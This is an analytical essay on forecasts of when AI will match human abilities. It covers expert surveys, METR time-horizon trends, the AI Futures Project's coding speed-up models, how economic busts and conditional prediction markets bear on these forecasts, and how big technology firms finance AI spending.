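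The forecasts below are ordered roughly from the lowest threshold to the highest. Metaculus is the hardest to place because of its robotics condition. Higher thresholds don't always have later dates, mainly because the forecasts were made in different years. Those made in 2026 predict earlier dates than older forecasts do for comparable or easier thresholds. The only forecast made in 2026 about matching the ordinary adult comes from one man.

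| Forecast | When made | Threshold | Median or stated date | Decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | Mental tasks that people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil | Since the 1990s | Strict Turing test | 2029 | 2020s |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Typical human, most professions | 2040 | 2040s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Median paid worker, almost all tasks | 2059 | 2050s |
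| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | Four conditions, one involving robotics | November 2030 | 2030s |
| Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028–2029 | 2020s |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Top tenth of professionals, every non-physical occupation | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall | 2050s |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2040s |
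| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 | 2110s |

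## Dates calculated from trends

Some forecasters calculate a date from measurements of AI progress instead of asking people for one. They choose something to measure, estimate how fast it is growing, decide what level would count as arrival, and extend the trend until it reaches that level. This takes judgment too, especially in choosing the level. But anyone who disagrees with the date can change one input and see how far the date moves, which nobody can do with a survey median.

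For several years the standard example was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain. Her comparisons ranged from the processing a brain does between birth and adulthood to the vastly larger amount done over the whole of evolution. She then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make such a training run affordable. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The weak point was the estimate of the compute needed, because the comparisons differed by many orders of magnitude and nobody could test them on the AI of the day.

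### METR's time horizon

Most recent calculations start from what AI systems can do, and the most popular measure is METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. An AI then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

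GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. GPT-5's chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

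*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The doubling then sped up. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). By spring 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*).

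On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier version of the data, found the same rate and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

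Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, about a work week. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that by March she thought this much too conservative, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

Errors in the measured time horizon have a fairly small effect on the dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move a date by a little over four months at the current pace.

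A harder problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length made tasks hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth was easy to achieve, and nobody knows whether going from week-long tasks to year-long ones will be.

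The date also depends on what horizon counts as an Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's coding milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, used to require success on 80% of tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A work year of 2,000 hours is about 645 times the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR reported in May 2026, or 9.3 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, this takes 37 months and gives a date of mid-2029. His old three-year requirement would have added about six months.

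The result changes much more if the doublings get faster. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a year after 25 months, in mid-2028. After 40 months it is infinite, because the doubling times (4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on) add up to 40. Eli Lifland, who worked on the project's forecasts from the start, argues in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. He also thinks that a worker who can manage a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one. He gives about 90% weight to some acceleration of this kind, but says its shape is very hard to determine.

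Even a perfect forecast of coding ability would not tell us when AI will match the average human, because AI is weaker at other skills. Follow-up work described by METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight than on coding tasks, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If that gap still holds, and if visual skills improve as fast as coding does now, they are 19 to 24 months behind coding. Judgment is another weak area. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

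### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model simulates a feedback loop in AI research. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the compute used to train the leading AI multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable and does more of the research, which improves the algorithms and raises effective compute further. To get a date, the project has to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

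Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used the time horizon alone until August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they called its weaknesses huge, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the milestone or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other methods and combined all three in a weighted mixture.

The method they trust most uses the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading labs. The speed-up is harder to measure than a time horizon, but people disagree less about how large it would be at the milestone.

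The third method uses a curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to Epoch's index of benchmark results. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 index points. The method extends this curve and relies on a guess of how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the method uses a current rate of five to seven times a year because growth was expected to slow.

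All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned subconsciously toward their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached similar dates.

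### The coding speed-up, worked through

The project also offers a simple version of the speed-up method that anyone can do on a calculator. A speed-up of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows is the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present speed-up of 2x, an excess that doubles every 5 months, and a target of 20x. The excess therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

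months = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates.

| Present speed-up | Months per doubling | Target | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
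| 2x | 10 | 20x | 42 | February 2030 |
| 2x | 5 | 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| 2x | 5 | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The target has the least effect on the date, although it looks like the most arbitrary input. Raising it from 10x to 32x adds nine months. The doubling time has a large effect because the waiting time is proportional to it. The present speed-up matters most when it is small, since an excess of 0.04 has to double more than four times just to reach the excess of 1 that Kokotajlo assumes.

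The values in the table are moderate. The 4x comes from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, while a METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks its own figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Combining 4x with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives May 2027, while 1.2x with 10 months gives early 2032.

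The doubling time also has the weakest evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x went from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about two months each. This estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo went up to 5 months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so they are not fully comparable. Both are also employees' opinions of their own company's product. A constant exaggeration would affect the doubling time less than one that grew as enthusiasm spread through the company.

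### From coding to the top experts

An Automated Coder can write the programs for an experiment but may not know which experiments are worth running. In the model's next stage, AI develops research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The project calls an AI with enough research taste a Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The last stage relevant here is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

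How long these stages take depends on whether AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. The authors also expect the later stages to follow quickly if the coder arrives soon, because an early coder would show that capability takes less compute and research than people feared. In August they lengthened their forecast for the later stages somewhat, having realized that a lab must train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm.

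In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August revision made the project's dates slightly earlier. None of the authors simply accepts the model's output, and their adjustments go in different directions:

- Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier, based on a comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario. Progress had run at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.
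- Lifland moved his later to allow for errors in the model that nobody had found yet, and for a shortage of good training data. But he shortened the stages after coding, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.
- Brendan Halstead thought the model was too sure of itself. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he cut to 60% and 80%.

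Lifland had good reason for caution. The project's earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar but slightly harder milestone, while his own median was 2030, and in August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues revised their forecasts sharply in the opposite direction.

### The November revision

On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining roughly 29 points a year on a combined set of tests, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI's contribution to research.

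Multiplying the excess of 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, so AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded with a batch of new calculations for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
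|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028, so the chance they give to average-human AI by then must be at least as high. Legg gives 65% for the same period, but only for the lowest threshold, so they are more bullish than he is.

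This is a very large change to rest mainly on one report about one company. METR's confidence interval for the growth ratio of 1.9 is 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% is explicitly a guess. If the ratio were 1.3, which METR says would not surprise it, and the 80% stayed the same, AI would contribute a speed-up of 1.24x instead of 1.7x. The methods in the table also overlap, since most use Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of them.

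When a result looks very unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate assumes the measurement is right and discards more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulated futures. The authors, who published quickly, recognize part of this problem. They warned of possible errors and could not settle on why their model had failed. The result justifies moving a forecast earlier, but not all the way to February 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel has also moved his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also has a section on the many skeptics.

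### A trend that gives later dates

Revenue trends can support much later dates if the revenue threshold is higher. Proponents of multi-decade timelines start from what AI would earn if it did all the work that people can do remotely. Labor receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is roughly a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so $20 trillion is more sensible.

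In 2024 the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips. Reaching $20 trillion would take a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, full automation of remote work would arrive in the early 2030s. But fast-growing industries usually slow down, as internet companies did after 2000. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, each doubling takes 43% longer than the last, and the 200-fold increase takes about 33 years.

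The original version of this argument, from 2025, gave a median of about 20 years, with a 30% chance of full automation within ten. It also used a comparison with the brain, though a different one from Cotra's. If chips keep improving at the current rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the processing power of all human brains.

A slowdown in growth can indeed turn years into decades, but Nvidia's sales are a poor basis for the extrapolation because they measure what companies spend on AI, not what AI earns. The AI labs' own revenue is a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, coincidentally the same starting point, so it also needs 7.6 doublings to reach $20 trillion. If it grows sixfold a year, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, it gets there in mid-2029, or around 2039 with the same 30% slowdown per doubling.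 The slowdown still adds a decade, but because growth starts out faster, the date is two decades earlier than the one based on Nvidia's sales.

More fundamentally, the $20 trillion threshold marks when AI is deployed. AI might be able to do every remote job years before employers reorganize around it. It might also never earn $20 trillion, because competition could push its price far below the wages it replaced. The argument is therefore better evidence about when AI will do most remote work than about when it will be able to.

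The speed-up method has the opposite limitation, because it dates a capability, but only in coding. To get from coding to everything else, the project relies on AI speeding up AI research. Proponents of later dates doubt that this effect is strong enough, because researchers also need compute for experiments and data from the real world. They gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without much more compute. METR's 1.9 is far below tenfold, so it doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that AI can noticeably speed up its own development before it has automated much else, which they did not expect.

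### The economy inside the calculations

All of these methods depend on more than technology. The project measures progress against effective compute instead of calendar time because, as Lifland told AXRP, investment and chip production can't keep growing at their recent pace for long. If AI has not automated a good deal of work within a few years, he expects training compute to grow more slowly. The model therefore depends on a forecast of compute, which in turn depends on a forecast of spending. Halstead noted in August that these forecasts dated from the previous December and that he had since become more optimistic about capital expenditure. A downturn would instead make the forecasts too high.

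The assumption is easier to miss in the simple speed-up calculation because the formula doesn't include money. But its five-month doubling time comes from a period when labs were adding compute and staff very quickly. If slower growth in compute made each doubling take 20% longer than the one before, the 21 months would become 29, and the date would move from May 2028 to January 2029. The comparison with *AI 2027* has the same weakness. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) extended the pace they had measured up to then, but warned that they expected training compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly.

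A recession would distort revenue more than the other measures, because customers can cut their spending while the models stay just as capable. On the project's curve, a 20% fall in revenue would look like a loss of about 1.5 index points, or five weeks of progress. A lasting change in growth would distort the estimate more. If the leading company needs 20 times its present revenue (an invented figure), it will reach that level in 20 months if revenue grows sixfold a year, but in 52 months if revenue only doubles each year. Someone who relied on this method alone would conclude that the Automated Coder had been delayed by more than two and a half years, when customers might simply have had less to spend.

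The project now states its forecasts on the condition that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

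## What "unless the economy crashes" means

A forecast that assumes AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible excludes every future in which money, law or war slows it down. Expert surveys have included similar conditions since at least 2011, but people often quote the dates without them. So someone who hears "human-level AI by 2035" and adds "unless the economy crashes" may be repeating a condition the forecaster had already assumed.

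### Conditions already in the forecasts

The AI Futures Project adopted its condition in August 2026 to settle whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials had implied that they did, but the authors hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Their example of a non-technical slowdown is government intervention, but a bust should count too, since running out of money is not a technical limit. The model already allows for a gradual slowdown in spending, so the most natural reading is that the condition excludes a sudden collapse.

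The big surveys have a vaguer condition. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the same words before its question about when machines would outdo people at every task. A nuclear war would count as a major disruption, but an ordinary recession probably wouldn't, because universities and laboratories kept working through the one in 2008–09. An investment bust is harder to classify, since it could halve the budgets of the companies that build the largest models while leaving most of science alone. Respondents who read the condition differently would be giving dates based on different assumptions.

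In 2011, Alexander Kruel began interviewing experts by email for the community blog LessWrong. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. *Interview series on risks from AI* gives the condition he set as "assuming beneficial political and economic development and that no global catastrophe halts progress". Taken literally, this excludes a stagnant decade as well as a crash. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 20 of the 37 interviewees gave a full set of dates, with medians of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

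In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Pei Wang, who works on general-purpose AI, and the author J. Storrs Hall both gave 2030 as their 50% date. Kevin Korb of Monash University gave 2200 but called the assumptions unrealistic because there would be disruptions.

Also in 2011, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at a conference a similar question but ruled out only a global catastrophe. The median answer was 2050, 15 years later than Kruel's. The respondents and the threshold were also different, so this doesn't show that assuming good economic conditions moves the date forward by 15 years.

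Shane Legg, another of Kruel's interviewees, repeated his forecast in his own post that December, assuming that nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. TIME reported his 2011 answer as a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, without any condition.

Other questions have no such clause. Grace and colleagues left it out before their question about occupations. They suggest that the omission could conceivably explain why respondents gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks, if respondents expected a major disruption to science. A rough calculation makes that unlikely. Respondents gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task by the early 2030s if nothing disrupted science, but only a 10% chance that machines would do every occupation by 2037. If the clause were the only difference, the chance of avoiding a disruption could be at most 0.10 / 0.25, or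 40%. Respondents would then have had to expect at least a 60% chance of a disruption bad enough to stop AI within 14 years, which seems implausibly high.

Forecasters on Metaculus have to allow for disruptions even without a reminder, because the site settles its questions by what actually happens. If a crash delays AI past the date they forecast, their forecast is wrong.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives both kinds of date for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading lab can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The dates from its models assume no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no significant disruption to supply chains. Its "all-things-considered" dates also account for influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics.

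| Forecaster | Medians from the two models | All-things-considered median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 and 2027 | 2028 |
| Three forecasters from FutureSearch | 2032 (one model only) | 2033 |

The adjustment is one to three years. The economy can account for only part of it, since Lifland was also allowing for unknown flaws in the model.

### From a conditional date to an overall one

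To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, a forecaster has to cover the remaining futures as well and weight each group by how likely it is:

P(AI by t) = P(AI by t | bust) × P(bust) + P(AI by t | no bust) × P(no bust)

Here t is a year, P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". "Bust" means a bust before year t and before AI arrives. The same rule works for a recession or a war.

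A forecaster who says "50% by 2033 unless the economy crashes" gives only P(AI by t | no bust). The overall probability also depends on the chance of a crash and the chance of AI by 2033 if one happens. How much these missing numbers matter depends mostly on what counts as a crash. Suppose it means a collapse with a 10% chance. If AI had no chance of arriving after a collapse, the overall probability would be 0.9 × 50%, or 45%. If the collapse made no difference, it would be 50%, so the clause lowers the forecast by at most five points. But if a crash means any sharp fall in AI spending, and the chance of that is 40%, the overall probability could be from 30% to 50%.

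The condition affects late dates more than early ones. Müller and Bostrom's median dates, which assume no major disruption, are 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. If there is a 15% chance of a disruption so severe that nobody ever builds such machines, the overall 50% date is later than 2040, as with the LEAP panel's dates, though probably still in the 2040s. But the overall probability can never exceed 85%, so there is no overall 90% date.

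The chance of a bust also grows with the number of years a forecast covers. If it is 10% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one bust is 19% over two years and 65% over ten. A bust is unlikely to affect Legg's forecast for the end of 2027, but several could happen before the LEAP panel's dates.

FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) makes the same argument about governments. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, expected AI to develop more slowly than in the scenario, which would give the US government more time to intervene. It says the scenario leaves out early government action for the sake of the narrative, though such action might matter more than anything else. Its example was the large tariffs the US had imposed on foreign chip suppliers the day before *AI 2027* came out.

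*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters can reasonably leave such shocks out of a model, but should say so and estimate how likely the shocks are. When the essay appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave China about a 22% chance of invading Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. The author thought the 22% figure was a bit high and had bet against it.

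Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so an invasion could delay AI. As an example with invented numbers, a forecaster might give AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 without an invasion and a 45% chance with one. Using Manifold's 37% chance of an invasion, the overall chance is 0.37 × 45% + 0.63 × 70%, or about 61%. Ignoring the possibility of an invasion would make the forecast nine points too high.

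### A bust as a cause and as evidence

If spending on AI collapsed in 2028, forecasters would have two reasons to predict a later date for AI matching the average human. Labs would have less money for compute and staff, which would slow their progress. Investors might also have left because AI was doing worse than they had hoped, in which case the collapse would be evidence of an existing problem that would have delayed AI even if they had stayed.

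Some of the people who predicted a bust in 2025 expected this. They argued that language models had basic weaknesses and that each tenfold increase in compute was harder to pay for and produced less improvement than the one before, so AI would never raise productivity enough to repay its investors. If they were right, the same weaknesses would cause the bust and delay human-level AI, and rescuing the investors would do little to speed it up. AI's progress in 2026 counts against their premise, but their conclusion does follow from it.

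A hypothetical example shows how much the difference can matter. In it, AI has a 60% chance of being promising and a 40% chance of being disappointing. A bust follows in 20% of the promising cases and 70% of the disappointing ones. Without a bust, the chance that AI matches the average human by 2035 is 80% if AI is promising and 30% if it is disappointing. A bust lowers each chance by 10 percentage points. The results for 1,000 such futures are as follows.

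| Futures | Number | AI arrives by 2035 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising, no bust | 480 | 384 | 80% |
| Promising, bust | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| Disappointing, no bust | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Disappointing, bust | 280 | 56 | 20% |
| All without a bust | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| All with a bust | 400 | 140 | 35% |

The chance of a bust is 40%. AI arrives by 2035 in 70% of the futures without a bust and 35% of those with one, a gap of 35 points. But the bust itself lowers the chance of arrival by only 10 points in any given future. The other 25 points arise because AI is promising in 80% of the futures without a bust and only 30% of those with one. Promise adds 50 points to the chance of arrival, so this 50-point difference accounts for 25 points of the gap (0.5 × 50).

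The overall probability of AI by 2035 is 56%. If busts were impossible, AI would arrive in 80% of the 600 promising futures and 30% of the 400 disappointing ones, which is 600 in 1,000, or 60%. The risk of a bust therefore lowers the probability by only four percentage points.

So the forecast "70% unless there is a bust" is correct in this example but easy to misread. If governments and central banks prevented every bust, the chance would be 60%, not 70%, because preventing a bust doesn't make disappointing AI any better. The 70% is higher because the absence of a bust, when nobody has prevented one, is evidence that AI is progressing well.

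The same logic applies to booms. In the example, a forecaster who sees no bust should raise the probability that AI is promising from 60% to 80%. Anyone who would move their date later after a crash, because investors must know something about AI's prospects, should also have moved it earlier while investment was soaring.

How much investors know about AI's prospects is debatable. Prices fall for many reasons that have little to do with AI research, and anyone can test the models directly. If tests had already established that AI was promising, a bust would lower the chance of arrival only from 80% to 70%, because it would add no evidence on that question.

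### Why the trigger matters

How much of the gap to apply depends partly on what caused the bust. Suppose a war or a jump in oil prices sets off a bust that would have happened whether or not AI was promising. The bust is then no evidence about AI, so the probability that AI is promising stays at 60%. The chance of arrival is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%, compared with 60% without the bust. The bust causes the entire 10-point difference.

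If weak AI results set off the bust, and forecasters take this as proof that AI is disappointing, the chance of arrival is only 20%. The bust still causes just 10 points of the fall, because the chance would have been 30% if AI had disappointed without a bust.

A rise in interest rates falls between these cases. It starts outside the AI industry, but it most hurts companies that depend on borrowed money and have little revenue to repay it. Suppose it causes a bust 30% of the time if AI is promising and 50% of the time if AI is disappointing. After such a bust, the probability that AI is promising is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.20), or 47%, and the chance of arrival by 2035 is 44%.

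| What forecasters know | Chance that AI is promising | Chance of AI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 56% |
| A bust, cause unknown | 30% | 35% |
| A bust set off by war or oil prices | 60% | 50% |
| A bust set off by interest rates | 47% | 44% |
| A bust set off by weak AI results | 0% | 20% |

In this example, the chance of AI by 2035 after a bust ranges from 20% to 50% depending on the trigger, even though the direct damage is always the same. Real triggers would also differ in the direct damage they do. A war over Taiwan could destroy chip factories, which a rise in interest rates cannot do, so its direct damage would be more than the 10 points assumed here.

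"Weak AI results" can also mean several things. A model that fails to improve despite far more compute suggests a later capability date. Investors may sell just as fast if customers adopt AI more slowly than expected, a much-advertised product flops, or one struggling company leaves the market, but these events mainly suggest a later deployment date. The models could be on course to match an average adult even while the companies that sell them were losing money.

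### What a conditional prediction market would measure

A conditional prediction market is a natural way to estimate how a bust would affect AI. Traders buy shares that pay $1 if AI arrives by 2035. If no bust happens first, the market cancels the trades and returns everyone's money. A second market cancels its trades if a bust does happen first. The prices in the two markets should approximate the two conditional probabilities in the rule.

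With the numbers in the example, shares would trade at about 35 cents in the bust market and 70 cents in the other. The 35-point gap reflects more than the effect of the bust itself, because traders profit by predicting what will happen in the futures with a bust, including the effects of whatever caused it. Suppose a trader correctly believes that a bust lowers the chance of AI by only 10 points and so pays 60 cents for a share in the bust market. If a bust happens, AI arrives only 35% of the time, so the trader loses 25 cents a share on average.

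The gap is the right number for some purposes. An investor or researcher who has just seen a bust and knows nothing about its cause should put the probability of AI at 35%. A government deciding whether to rescue the industry needs the effect instead, because a rescue would raise the probability of AI by 10 points, not 35.

More specific markets could estimate the effect of a bust more accurately. One approach is to compare futures in which AI had the same score on a capability index before any bust. If the score captured everything that made AI promising, the remaining gap would be 10 points. No index captures all of that, so some of the difference in AI's promise would remain. Another approach is to count only busts that follow an outside shock, such as a specified rise in the price of oil. But each extra condition makes the bets less likely to count, and few people want to tie up money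 in a bet that the market will probably cancel.

The order of events matters too. AI might arrive in 2030 and a crash follow in 2032, perhaps because investors had overestimated the profits. That crash couldn't have delayed AI, but under a carelessly worded market this would still be a future with both a bust and AI. Suppose this happens in 100 of the 420 futures in the example where AI arrives without an earlier bust. There would then be 500 futures with a bust, 240 of them with AI, and 500 without, 320 of them with AI. The prices would be 48 and 64 cents, so the gap would shrink from 35 points to 16 even though a bust would delay AI by just as much as before.

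Excluding crashes that come after AI arrives creates a smaller problem. The longer AI takes, the more time there is for a crash to come first, so slow progress would look like a result of crashes. A better question would set a fixed period for the crash, such as 2027, and ask whether AI will arrive by 2035. All bets would be cancelled if AI arrived before that period ended.

Forecasters seldom publish the chance of AI by a given year if a bust or recession happens. Manifold's odds on Taiwan show how likely one possible trigger is, but not when AI would arrive after it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls for forecasts of AI in the event of a war, and describes the existing discussion as more than two years old. Lifland and Jurkovic's all-things-considered dates combine the economy with every other influence, so readers can't work out from them what the two expected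 after a bust.

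## From a downturn to less computing power

A downturn would delay AI mainly by leaving the labs with less compute than they would otherwise have had. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered whether physical limits would stop compute from growing. At the recent growth rate, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. They think chip production could support ten times that much, and that energy probably won't be the limit before 2030. But this growth depends on continued investment. They say nobody knows whether investment will continue, and that this is a major reason AI's capabilities in the coming years are uncertain.

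### Who pays for AI

Most of the money comes from a few very large technology companies. With their third-quarter results, five of them gave plans for 2026 capital expenditure that total up to $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Only Microsoft had positive free cash flow that quarter, meaning its operations brought in more cash than it spent on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. The other four had to use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the shortfall. The bond figures below come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Brill (2026), who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco.

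| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Bonds issued in 2026, by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative | $99 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative | $80 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive | None |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Negative | $25 billion |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Up to $88 billion | Negative | No figure |

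Amazon's bond issues equal 45% of its planned capital expenditure, and Alphabet's equal 39%. Some of the money may have gone to other uses, so these percentages don't show how much of the companies' data center spending is funded by debt. Borrowing on this scale is new. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports that hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. So far in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have issued about $229 billion.

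Brill thinks the hyperscalers can carry this debt. It has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. But this measure ignores the falling value of equipment, a large cost for anyone who owns AI chips. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* notes that faster chips replace the current ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

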